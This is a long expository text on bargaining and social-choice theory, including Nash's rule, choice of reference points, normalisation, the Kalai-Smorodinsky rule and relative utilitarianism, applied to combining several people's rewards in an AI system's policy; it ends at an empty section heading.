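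For two people, a symmetric ranking with translation independence must treat any two lists with the same sum as tied. Suppose it put (3, 1) above (2, 2). Subtracting 1 from person 1's values and adding 1 to person 2's turns these into (2, 2) and (1, 3), so the ranking must also put (2, 2) above (1, 3). By symmetry, (1, 3) ties with (3, 1), so (2, 2) ranks above (3, 1), which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that (2, 2) ranks higher leads to the same contradiction, so the two lists must tie. The same argument works for any other pair of lists with equal sums.

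For scale independence, halving person 1's values and doubling person 2's turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (2, 2) and (1, 4), respectively. The same reasoning shows that lists with equal products must tie.

Endriss states similar results with a longer list of conditions. The ranking must treat people symmetrically, respect unanimous preferences, ignore anyone the choice does not affect, and never count a transfer as a loss if it reduces inequality without changing the total. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that the classical characterisation of the utilitarian rule still holds when restricted to people whose utilities are smooth and have a comparable unit.

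### Why a reference point is necessary

If each person's unit and zero are both arbitrary, a ranking should satisfy both scale independence and translation independence. Without a reference point, this requirement reduces the problem to one that Kenneth Arrow proved has no acceptable solution.

The argument also uses Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on people's values for those two outcomes. (Nash's axiom of the same name is about removing options from the feasible set.) Suppose person 1 values policy A at 1 and another policy at 0.2. Multiplying by 1.25 and adding 98.75 turns these values into 100 and 99. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. If such changes must not affect the ranking, the only information in person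 1's values that can affect it is which of the two policies they prefer.

A fair compromise depends on how strongly people prefer each outcome, as well as the order in which they rank them. Suppose A is worth 1 to person 1 and 0.2 to person 2, B is worth 0 and 1, and A′, a slightly worse version of A, is worth 0.9 and 0.1. Person 1 prefers both A and A′ to B, and person 2 prefers B to both. A rule that uses only the order of preferences, and treats all people equally and all outcomes equally, must declare a tie between A and B and between A′ and B. A and A′ therefore tie with each other, although both people prefer A.

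Giving up equal treatment does not help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when the analyst has cardinal utilities but no way to compare them between people. With three or more outcomes, if a rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible set of utilities, follows unanimous preferences and meets Arrow's independence condition, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's strict preferences always decide the ranking.

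Each person also assigns a value to a reference outcome. If person 1 values it at 0, the gains from the two policies are 1 and 0.2, a ratio of 5. After the same change of scale, the policies are worth 100 and 99 and the reference outcome is worth 98.75, so the gains are 1.25 and 0.25, and the ratio is still 5. A rule can compare these ratios even if each person's unit is unknown. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) describe this as trading off people's interests by comparing each person's improvements only with that person's own benchmark.

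Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura took this approach in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They assumed an origin, an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and gave conditions that single out the product of people's gains over it. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for engineers who design automated systems. It relaxes Arrow's condition so that the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on people's values for one fixed benchmark. If the benchmark is worse for everyone than any other feasible outcome, the only rules left are products of people's gains over it, possibly with each person's gain raised to a different power. Requiring equal treatment then makes the powers equal.

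*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) adds a case in which the raw product is justified. If each person's zero is meaningful and all values are positive, only the units are arbitrary, so no benchmark is needed. The following table combines the results. Every rule except the dictatorship has a weighted version, and requiring equal treatment removes the weights.

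| What the designer knows | Changes that must not matter | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's values, with arbitrary units and zeros | a_i V_i + b_i | Dictatorship |
| The same, plus a benchmark that is worst for everyone | a_i V_i + b_i, also at the benchmark | Product of gains over the benchmark |
| Arbitrary units, but meaningful zeros and positive values | a_i V_i | Raw product |
| A common unit, but arbitrary zeros | a V_i + b_i | Sum |

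Hall and colleagues apply this to households with solar panels. When the grid can't take all of their power, its operator must decide how much each household may feed in. Household i loses θ_i for each unit it can't feed in, and the operator may not know θ_i. If the benchmark is that nobody feeds in anything, a household that feeds in x_i gains θ_i times x_i. The θ_i factor out of the product of these gains, so the operator can maximise the product of the x_i without knowing them.

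A drawback of using a benchmark is that the ranking of two other outcomes can change when someone's value for the benchmark changes, even if nobody has changed their mind about either outcome. The theorem also assumes that the benchmark is worst for everyone. Many real fallbacks suit some people quite well, so choosing a benchmark is a separate problem.

### Should shifts be ruled out?

*Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) argues that analysts may rescale people's utilities in bargaining problems but should not shift them. Its example is someone who values a bike at 8 and a book at 2. Adding 5 to each gives 13 and 7, so the bike no longer counts for four times as much as the book, and adding 1,000 makes the two almost equal. A shift can also turn a good trade into a bad one, because someone who gives up more items than they receive loses the added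 constant more often than they gain it.

Nash's barter example shows what is wrong with this argument. Bill trades four items worth a total of 8 to him for three worth a total of 20. If every item becomes worth 13 more to him, he would be giving up 60 to receive 59, so he should refuse the trade. But this change gives Bill different preferences, because he now cares mainly about how many items he owns.

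In expected-utility theory, a shift adds the same constant to the value of every outcome, including the one without a trade. Bill's belongings are worth 12 to him before the trade and 24 after it. Adding 100 to both values gives 112 and 124, so his gain is still 12. The article defines the factors in its product as gains over the starting position, so the constant would cancel before the multiplication.

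The ratio between the gains from the bike and the book also stays the same after a shift, provided the reference point shifts too. The original values of 8 and 2 implicitly compare owning each item with owning neither, which is worth 0. After a shift of 5, the bike is worth 13, the book 7, and owning neither 5, so the gains are still 8 and 2. The article is right that the ratio of 13 to 7 is not a useful measure of this person's preferences, but the remedy is to move the reference point along with the values.

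Reward functions can cause the same confusion. A bonus on every step adds the same amount to each policy's total reward only if the task lasts equally long under all of them. If some policies finish sooner, the bonus adds more to the slower ones, just as the extra 13 per item added more to larger collections. It then changes which policies the person prefers, and a rule for combining rewards should respond to it.

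## Where can the zero point come from?

The zero point can be Nash's disagreement point, the value of any other outcome, or a number calculated from a person's values, such as their minimum or average. All of these shift along with the person's rewards. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), Shilov, He and colleagues evaluate road tolls using the cost at which each traveller would give up the trip as the zero point. They note that other applications could use a status quo, an outside option, a minimum level of service or a baseline allocation.

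The dispute is then about which reference to use. In the running example, the system chooses policy A with probability x and B otherwise, and Nash's rule maximises (x − d1)(1 − 0.8x − d2). The solution is

x = 0.625 + 0.5d1 − 0.625d2,

as long as x is between 0 and 1 and nobody ends up below d. If person 1's zero point rises by 0.1, person 1 gets 0.05 more. If person 2's zero point rises by 0.1, x falls by 0.0625 and person 2 gets 0.05 more. Each person therefore keeps half of any rise in their own zero point, at the other's expense, and has a reason to overstate it.

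| Zero point | d | x | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | (0, 0) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Each person's worst outcome, if the system can't do nothing | (0, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| An even mixture of A and B | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| An older model that follows A 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing | (0.8, 0.16) | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.26 |

### A real fallback

What would actually happen without an agreement is a natural zero point for predicting what negotiators will do, but it can be hard to identify. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) found that when people take turns making offers, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided the analyst picks the right disagreement point. The right point depends on why people want to settle. If they are impatient,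 it is what they get while the talks continue, but if they fear a breakdown, it is what they would get afterwards. For workers on strike, it might be strike pay in the first case and the wage in a different job in the second.

A better offer elsewhere, called an outside option, needs separate treatment. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) consider it naive to use outside options as disagreement points, as economists have often done. Their analysis predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if the person would actually leave, and this prediction performed well in their experiment.

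Suppose person 1 in the running example could get 0.5 elsewhere, which would leave person 2 with 0. Using (0.5, 0) as the disagreement point raises x from 0.625 to 0.875. But person 1 already gets 0.625 from the original deal, so under the strategic analysis, person 1 has no reason to leave and x stays at 0.625. If the outside option were worth 0.7 instead, person 1 would leave unless the deal matched it, and x would rise to 0.7.

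Often there is no clear fact about what would happen without an agreement. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, gives the example of two roommates in the only available apartment in town, negotiating over cleaning, music and guests. If they don't agree, they will still live together and settle into some pattern of behaviour, but the description of the problem doesn't determine which one.

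A similar difficulty arises in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), which applies Nash's rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories replace the bargainers, and the person's credence in each theory (how likely they think it is to be true) replaces bargaining power. Theories don't literally negotiate, so nothing in the world settles what would happen if they failed to agree. A developer whose users disagree about how a chatbot should behave is in a similar position, because the developer will probably release some version anyway.

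### The status quo or an existing model

If a model is already in use, a developer can avoid hypothetical questions by setting d to the values of its current policy under each person's reward function. The new policy then leaves nobody worse off than they are now, which gives everyone a reason to accept it.

The drawback is that this zero point preserves existing advantages. The older model in the table mostly served person 1. Nash's rule improves on it for both people, but person 2 still gets only 0.26, compared with 0.5 when doing nothing is the zero point.

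If the older model had followed an even mixture of A and B, it would already have been efficient. Any change would then hurt someone, so the old policy is the only one that leaves nobody below d, and both gains are zero. The same is true if the older model always chose A, although person 2 gets very little from that policy.

If the zero point is the present policy, and that policy is already the best possible one for even one person, that person's gain can't rise above zero. Every policy that the rule allows then has a product of zero, so the product can't be used to choose among them, even if some would help everyone else a great deal.

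### What each person could secure alone

The zero point could also be the highest value that each person can guarantee themselves, whatever the others do. Nobody would have a reason to accept an agreement that gives them less. This value is easy to define in a game where each player has their own moves, but harder to define when one AI system acts for everyone, because its users may have no separate moves.

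Analysts can also try to predict how people would act without an agreement. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) applies this approach to a model's training losses instead of people's rewards. A competitive phase finds a Nash equilibrium, and the losses at that point become the disagreement levels. A cooperative phase then maximises the product of the improvements over those levels. But a game can have several equilibria, in which case someone has to choose one.

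The economist Sákovics proposes a more general "disagreement function", which assigns a disagreement point to every feasible set based on how an open conflict would end. This requires a model of the conflict, and it can reward people for being able to do harm. If person 1 could lower person 2's fallback from 0 to −0.6, x would rise from 0.625 to 1.

When the decision is about dividing resources, the disagreement point can instead be the result of giving each person a share to use as they like. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) builds a theory of moral uncertainty on this idea. Each moral theory has an imagined representative, who receives a share of the decision-maker's money in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is the result when each representative spends their share as their theory recommends.

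In one of their examples, Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for children abroad and another that favours local soup kitchens. Neither theory's representative can offer the other anything, so Jane splits her money in proportion to her credences. In a second example, one theory favours a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme. If each programme gets half the money, their effects cancel out, and each theory values the result at 0. The representatives agree to spend everything on malaria nets instead, because each theory values that at 3.

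If the options are indivisible, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each representative's chance of making the decision equals the credence in their theory. In the running example, an equal lottery between the two people gives the even mixture of A and B, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

A lottery does leave room for a deal when there is a good compromise. In another of their examples, ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries are in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it but drowns the others. Leaving both open saves some of each, while partly blocking both kills them all. Under one theory, all the animals count equally, and under the other, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

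| Action | Value if all count equally | Value if canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both open | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

With equal credences, the lottery is worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the second. Leaving both shafts open is worth more to each theory, and it is Nash's solution. Sometimes no deal is possible, and the decision-maker has to follow the lottery. If someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires killing one person to save two, the lottery gives a 10% chance of killing. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version of their theory, in which the decision-maker takes the lottery's most probable action instead of drawing lots.

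Defining people's shares can be contentious too, because it can decide the outcome. Suppose spending a whole budget on person 1's project is worth 10 to person 1 and nothing to person 2, while spending it on person 2's project is worth 10 to person 2 and 4 to person 1. If each spends half the budget on their own project, person 1 gets a value of 7 and person 2 gets 5, and no deal can improve on this for both. If the zero point is an unspent budget instead, Nash's rule gives only a sixth of the money to person 1's project, and the values become 5 and 8.3. Person 1 would rather have kept half the budget, and their project gets less than half here because they also like person 2's project.

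### Each person's worst outcome

Setting each person's worst available outcome to zero requires no history, forecasts or property rights. It also follows from a simple condition on how a ranking should respond to new options. Adding an option shouldn't change how the existing options and lotteries over them compare if everyone finds the new option at least as good as the worst one they already had. If a ranking meets this condition, treats people equally, and always puts one lottery above another when everyone prefers it, then it must go by the product of people's gains over their worst outcomes. Economists call this bottom-calibrated Nash welfarism.

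The condition suits cases where the worst outcome is clear but the best is not. If relatives are dividing an inheritance of unknown size, for example, the worst outcome for each is to receive nothing.

When the worst outcome is hard to identify, the ranking can instead be made independent of new options that nobody likes better than their existing favourite. Together with the other two conditions, this leads to top-calibrated Nash welfarism, which sets each person's best outcome to zero and ranks outcomes higher when the product of people's shortfalls from their best is smaller.

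The two rankings have almost opposite effects. In the running example, the shortfalls are 1 − x and 0.8x. Their product is 0 if the system always chooses A or always chooses B, and its maximum on the efficient frontier is 0.2, at the even mixture. Top calibration therefore ranks A and B joint first and the even mixture below both. It is a poor way to find compromises because it gives the best possible score to any policy that is somebody's favourite, even if everyone else hates it. Bottom calibration gives the worst possible score to any policy that leaves somebody at their worst outcome, and it favours randomising between two options that it ranks equally.

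Bottom calibration has a weakness too, because options nobody wants can affect the choice. In the running example, if doing nothing is an option, each person's worst outcome is worth 0, so the zero point is (0, 0) and x = 0.625. If doing nothing isn't an option, person 2's worst outcome is policy A, which is worth 0.2. The zero point becomes (0, 0.2), and x falls to 0.5. Person 1 therefore loses 0.125 when the system loses an option it would never have chosen. Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the zero point d stays the same.

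Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example of how a hopeless option can change a decision. A grant-maker receives four applications and is unsure whether all sentient animals count morally or only humans do.

| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
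| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker has equal credence in both theories. Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the highest product, 5 × 9 = 45. With the experiments, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0. Cash transfers now have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. The choice switches to cash transfers, even though they are worse than eradicating the disease under the only theory on which the experiments are objectionable.

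Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this kind of dependence as a reason to set each party's zero point at their worst outcome among the efficient options only. The rat experiments then have no effect, and in the running example x is 0.5 whether or not the system can do nothing. But an efficient option can still change the result without being used. Suppose the system could also follow a policy worth 1.1 to person 1 and −1 to person 2. This policy is efficient because it is the best one for person 1. Person 2's worst efficient outcome falls from 0.2 to −1, and Nash's rule now always chooses A, which lowers person 2's value from 0.6 to 0.2.

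### A reference point chosen together with the solution

Vartiainen proposes a rule for cases like the roommates', where the analyst knows only the feasible set. The rule picks a solution s and a reference outcome r at the same time, by finding the feasible pair with the largest product

(s1 − r1)(s2 − r2),

where s is at least as good as r for both people. Given r, the best s is the ordinary Nash solution. Given s, the best r comes from turning the problem upside down and applying Nash's rule to people's losses.

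The reference outcome need not be what would happen if talks failed. Vartiainen suggests viewing negotiation as narrowing the options until only two remain, one of which is clearly better for both people. He extends Nash's four axioms to pairs of outcomes and proves that only this rule satisfies them. Under the extended independence axiom, for example, if the feasible set shrinks but still contains some of the selected pairs, the rule must select exactly those pairs.

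In the running example, doing nothing gives both people their lowest value, so r = (0, 0) and x = 0.625. In other cases the result can differ from bottom calibration, because r must be the outcome of an available policy, and there may be no policy that gives everyone their worst outcome at once. For example, no mixture of A and B gives the values (0, 0.2).

Vartiainen's theorem covers only two people, and it requires the feasible set to contain one outcome that is better for both of them than another. If doing nothing isn't an option, only the mixtures of A and B remain. Switching from one mixture to another makes one person better off and the other worse off, so the theorem doesn't apply.

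Bad options can still affect the choice. Suppose the system could follow a policy worth −1 to person 1 and 0 to person 2. That policy would become the reference outcome, and x would fall from 0.625 to 0.125. The extended independence axiom allows this because the selected pair has changed.

### Sensitivity to the default

Errors in the zero point don't change Nash's choice if they raise each person's zero point in proportion to that person's gain at the solution. In the running example, moving d from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.2) leaves x at 0.625.

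The choice can also be stable across different zero points when one compromise stands out. In the mineshaft example, the zero point could be the lottery (15, 7.5), the worst outcomes overall (0, 0) or the worst efficient outcomes (10, 5). Nash's rule leaves both shafts open in all three cases. The running example is much more sensitive to the zero point because its efficient policies lie on a straight line, so no mixture of A and B stands out as a compromise.

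A very bad reference outcome can let a theory with little credence determine the choice. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that values two options at 1 and 0, and 1% credence in a theory that values them at 0 and 1. If the reference outcome is worth 0 on the second theory but less than −99 on the first, Nash's rule always picks the option that the second theory values more. On the first theory, both options improve on the reference outcome so much that the difference between them hardly affects the percentage gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition under which this happens, and note that many people would find the result objectionably fanatical. A designer who uses the worst imaginable outcome as the zero point therefore risks ignoring the preferences of the people who fear that outcome most.

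Defaults that some people like cause the opposite problem, because those people have little to gain from a deal and so have a strong bargaining position. If the default is that no more children are born, anti-natalists, who think creating people is wrong, have this advantage. If the default is that the world continues as it is, people who are content with it do.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe an extreme case. George has saved for a car and is unsure whether morality requires him to give the money to charity. A demanding moral theory requires the donation, while common-sense morality permits either choice. The common-sense representative is equally happy with both uses of the money, so no deal can improve on its default, and every product is zero. They also stipulate that George may either give everything away or give only the demanding theory's share.

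Leaving indifferent parties out of the product would avoid the zeros, but any losses to them would then not count. Allowing outcomes that leave some people worse off than the default would make more compromises possible, but those people would no longer have a reason to take part.

The result also depends on whether people bargain over each decision separately or over all of them together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two moral theories and two decisions. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. The theories rank the options differently in both decisions, but the first gives most weight to the donation and the second to the killing.

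| Jenny's actions | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, donate to reducing extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, donate to reducing extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, donate to homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, donate to homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny has equal credence in both theories and applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, with the worst outcomes as the zero point, she tosses a coin for each. The expected value is then 0 on both theories. If she applies the rule to both decisions together, she lets the two die and donates to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 on each theory. Setting a separate zero point for each decision fails to account for one decision mattering much more than the other on one theory.

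Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem, since nobody can plan all their decisions at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both actions together, so she should. By the same reasoning, a developer who can choose a system's whole policy at once should multiply people's gains from the whole policy instead of applying the rule separately to each request.

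## What do ratios and normalised scores add?

Choosing a zero point sets where each person's gains start. A designer may also want to put everyone's rewards on a common scale by dividing each person's numbers by a quantity specific to that person. If the designer divides a person's value by their value under a baseline policy, the result no longer depends on the arbitrary unit, but it still depends on the arbitrary zero. Dividing the person's gain by the largest gain they could get removes both.

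### Dividing a value by a baseline value

Suppose each person's score is V_i/b_i, where b_i is their value under a baseline policy. Doubling someone's rewards doubles both V_i and b_i, so the score stays the same. Adding a constant c to both values changes the score to (V_i + c)/(b_i + c).

Using these ratios in a product does not change which policy is chosen. In the running example, V1 = x and V2 = 1 − 0.8x, where x is the probability of policy A. If the baseline is the even mixture of A and B, which gives V1 = 0.5 and V2 = 0.6, the product of the ratios is V1V2/0.3. The 0.3 is the same for every policy, so the choice is still x = 0.625. If person 1's rewards all rise by 1, the choice drops to x = 0.125, as it does under the raw product.

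In a sum, the denominators act as weights. The sum of the ratios is

x/0.5 + (1 − 0.8x)/0.6 = 1.67 + 0.67x,

so the rule always chooses A. After adding 1 to person 1's rewards, the sum becomes

(x + 1)/1.5 + (1 − 0.8x)/0.6 = 2.33 − 0.67x,

and the rule always chooses B. Person 1's preferences are the same in both cases, but the weight on their improvements has fallen from 2 to 0.67.

Baselines near or below zero cause worse problems. Subtracting 0.49 from person 1's rewards leaves a baseline of 0.01 and gives person 1 a weight of 100. Subtracting 1 leaves a baseline of −0.5, and person 1's ratio becomes 2 − 2x, which falls as person 1 does better. Rewards fitted to comparisons have no fixed zero, so either problem can occur.

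Adding percentage improvements over a baseline, (V_i − b_i)/b_i, leads to the same choices as adding the ratios V_i/b_i, because each improvement is its ratio minus 1. Multiplying the improvements gives Nash's rule with the baseline as the zero point, provided the baselines are positive. As in a product of ratios, the denominators only scale the result by a constant, so they don't affect the choice.

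### Dividing a gain by the possible gain

The second construction is

s_i = (V_i − d_i)/(M_i − d_i),

where M_i is the best person i can get from any policy that leaves nobody below the zero point d. A constant added to someone's rewards cancels above and below the line, and so does a multiplier. The score is 0 at the zero point and 1 at the person's best outcome. With d = (0, 0), both people in the running example have M_i = 1.

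| What the rule does with the scores | Name | x | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them | Nash's rule | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Adds them | Relative utilitarianism | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Makes them equal, as high as possible | Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The product, the sum and the minimum give the same choices here as they did at the outset, because the example's numbers already ran from 0 to 1. But now those choices stay the same under any change of scale. If someone doubles person 2's rewards and adds 3, then d2 = 3 and M2 = 5, and person 2's scores are unchanged. So normalising makes the sum and the minimum independent of units, but adds nothing to Nash's rule, where the denominators cancel.

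*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the third rule to a single predictor that has to serve several groups of people. Each group's score is how much the predictor reduces the group's error relative to a baseline predictor, divided by the largest reduction possible for that group. Suppose the baseline is wrong 40% of the time for two groups, and the best possible error rate is 10% for one group and 35% for the other, whose outcomes are harder to predict. Minimising the worst group's error means giving up almost any improvement for the first group to get a tiny one for the second. A predictor with error rates of 25% and 37.5% achieves half of the possible reduction for each group.

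### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's efficiency, symmetry and invariance axioms but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Roughly, if the options change so that person 2 can get more at every utility level person 1 might demand, person 2 should not end up with less.

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose a system can follow B, worth (0, 1) to persons 1 and 2, a compromise worth (0.8, 0.8), or a policy worth (1, 0), and can randomise between them. Nash's rule chooses the compromise. Then a developer raises the last policy's worth to person 2 from 0 to 0.7. Nash's rule now chooses that policy, since 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.8 × 0.8, and person 2 falls from 0.8 to 0.7 because an option became better for them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still chooses the compromise. Relative utilitarianism has the same defect as Nash's rule here, because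 the improved policy's sum is 1.7 and the compromise's is 1.6.

The running example shows a milder version. If policy A were worth 0.4 to person 2 instead of 0.2, Nash's rule would raise x from 0.625 to 0.833. Person 2 would still get 0.5, and person 1 would get the whole benefit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would raise both people from 0.556 to 0.625.

*A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) outlines the proof that the axioms lead to this rule. The paper uses a slightly different monotonicity condition, under which adding options makes neither person worse off if d and both people's best outcomes stay the same.

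1. Normalise the values so that d is (0, 0) and the best outcomes are 1 and 1. Let (z, z) be the highest feasible point with equal scores.
2. Take the smaller set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (z, z) and (1, 0). Swapping the two people doesn't change it, so by symmetry and efficiency the rule must pick (z, z).
3. Restore the missing options. The best outcomes are still 1 and 1, so monotonicity guarantees each person at least z. No other feasible point gives them that.

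With three or more people, requiring equal scores can be wasteful. Suppose one plan is worth (1, 0, 1) to three people and another is worth (0, 1, 1). A coin toss between the plans gives them expected scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Equalising these would mean lowering the third person's score to 0.5, which helps nobody. A designer can avoid this by maximising the lowest score first and then the next lowest.

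One objection to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is that it depends on each person's best possible outcome, even when nobody would seriously propose it. Suppose the system could also follow a policy worth 1.2 to person 1 and nothing to person 2. Nash's rule would select the same policy as before, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would raise x from 0.556 to 0.612, and person 2's reward would drop to 0.51. Whether this is a fault depends on the dispute over irrelevant alternatives. Someone who thinks a compromise should take lost opportunities into account will think the same about new ones.

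### Relative utilitarianism

In its usual form, relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1, then adds the scores. John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all follow expected-utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank lotteries by some weighted sum of people's utilities. His theorem leaves the weights open. Relative utilitarianism sets each one to 1/(M_i − m_i), where M_i and m_i are the person's best and worst values. Nash's rule also implies weights, but these are 1/(V_i − d_i), where d_i is the person's disagreement value, so they depend on V_i, the value the person ends up with.

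Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They argue that Arrow's independence condition must be given up if indifference between options is to provide meaningful comparisons between people. We can only tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another by comparing both with other options, and the condition forbids a social ranking of the two from using those comparisons. Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the condition's requirement that social preferences ignore intensity. Nash's rule solves the same problem with one reference outcome, while relative utilitarianism uses two, the top and bottom of each person's scale.

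Other authors have derived relative utilitarianism in different ways. Karni and Weymark (2024) start from Harsanyi's axioms and add impartiality only for cases in which two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* starts from the rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of getting their favourite outcome, instead of their least favourite, against another person's. It shows that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies three axioms about these rates. Under that rule, a percentage point of this probability is worth the same whoever receives it.

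That is a clear idea of equality, but it applies to the scales, not the results. In the running example the rule always chooses A, although this leaves person 2 with only 0.2. Small changes in the rewards can also reverse its choice. If B were worth 0.19 to person 1 instead of 0, the rule would still always choose A. At 0.21 it would always choose B, and person 1 would get 0.21 instead of 1. Nash's rule would give each person about 0.6 at either value.

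Bad options can also reverse the rule's choice. Suppose we add a policy worth −1 to person 1 and 0 to person 2, which nobody prefers to doing nothing. Person 1's range doubles, so their weight halves. The sum becomes a constant minus 0.3x, and the rule switches from always A to always B. If we instead remove the option of doing nothing from the original set, person 2's worst outcome becomes 0.2. The two scores are then x and 1 − x, so every mixture has the same total.

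Nalebuff notes that Kenneth Arrow, and later Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, criticised the rule for this dependence on outcomes that everyone would reject. He replies that in bargaining the bottom of the scale is the disagreement point, which ought to matter even if nobody chooses it. If there is a genuine disagreement point, d stays at (0, 0) and adding the bad policy above does not change the rule's choice.

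### Gains and sacrifices

Normalised scores measure how far people have come from the zero point, but one could equally measure how far they remain from their best outcome. Nalebuff met this problem when his company was negotiating with a partner 2,000 times its size over savings of $5 million. The partner proposed keeping 80%, arguing that money mattered less to it, so this split would give both sides a similar gain in utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the partner could easily give up 80%.

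He asks for perspective invariance, meaning that a set of axioms should lead to the same outcome whether applied to gains over d or to sacrifices from the ideal point, where everyone gets their best. His example is a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, and Abe wants only two thirds. For each of them, value rises in proportion to the amount they eat, up to a maximum of 1 when they have all they want.

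| Rule | Abe's share | Bea's share | Abe's value | Bea's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's axioms applied to gains | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Nash's axioms applied to sacrifices | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Relative utilitarianism | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Nash's axioms give a different answer from each perspective, so each side will argue for the perspective that favours it. The other two rules give the same answer from both, because two people with equal scores also have equal shortfalls from 1, and maximising the sum of the scores also minimises the sum of the shortfalls.

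Nalebuff traces the problem to the enclosing step in Nash's proof, which adds imaginary options that are better for someone than anything they can actually get. In effect, this step lets Abe argue that Bea would have agreed to give him half the broccoli if he had wanted all of it, so she shouldn't penalise him for wanting less. Nalebuff therefore limits independence of irrelevant alternatives to cases where both people's best outcomes stay the same and no option leaves anyone below d. Together with efficiency, symmetry, scale independence and a continuity condition, this weaker axiom no longer singles out one rule, but it confines the choice to the part of the efficient frontier between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions. In the running example, x must lie between 0.556 and 1. Nash's 0.625 is inside this range, but his axioms' answer for sacrifices in the broccoli example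 is outside the corresponding range.

Nalebuff offers two further axioms, either of which narrows the range to a single rule. One lets a symmetric problem have a whole stretch of equally good solutions, and leads to relative utilitarianism. The other, cooperation reciprocity, leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In the running example, person 1 can have their best outcome and still leave person 2 with 0.2, so person 2 gets this 0.2 without any loss to person 1. In return, starting from B, person 2 should give up 0.089 to raise person 1 by 0.111, so that the sacrifice and the benefit add up to 0.2. This leads to the point (0.111, 0.911). The rule then splits the remaining conflict equally by taking the midpoint between that point and A, which gives both people 0.556.

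The case for sharing such benefits is that they usually depend on both people. If one person likes beets and the other doesn't, a deal over beets and broccoli can help both, and we could equally well credit either person's tastes for the benefit. Nash's rule gives the whole benefit to one side here.

Laboratory bargaining experiments don't settle whether people prefer equal gains or equal sacrifices. Nalebuff reports that when participants in a 1974 experiment by Nydegger and Owen divided tokens worth different amounts to each of them, they came closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. But in one of the games that Roth and Malouf ran in 1979, eight of nine results were at or near equal gains.

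The conflict with Nash's rule also depends on how one weakens his contraction independence axiom. *On perspective invariance in bargaining* (2026) gives a different version of the axiom, under which an extension of Nash's solution is perspective invariant. A designer who finds the two-sided test convincing therefore doesn't have to abandon the product, though the ordinary product of gains over d still fails the test.

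### Individual and collective normalisation

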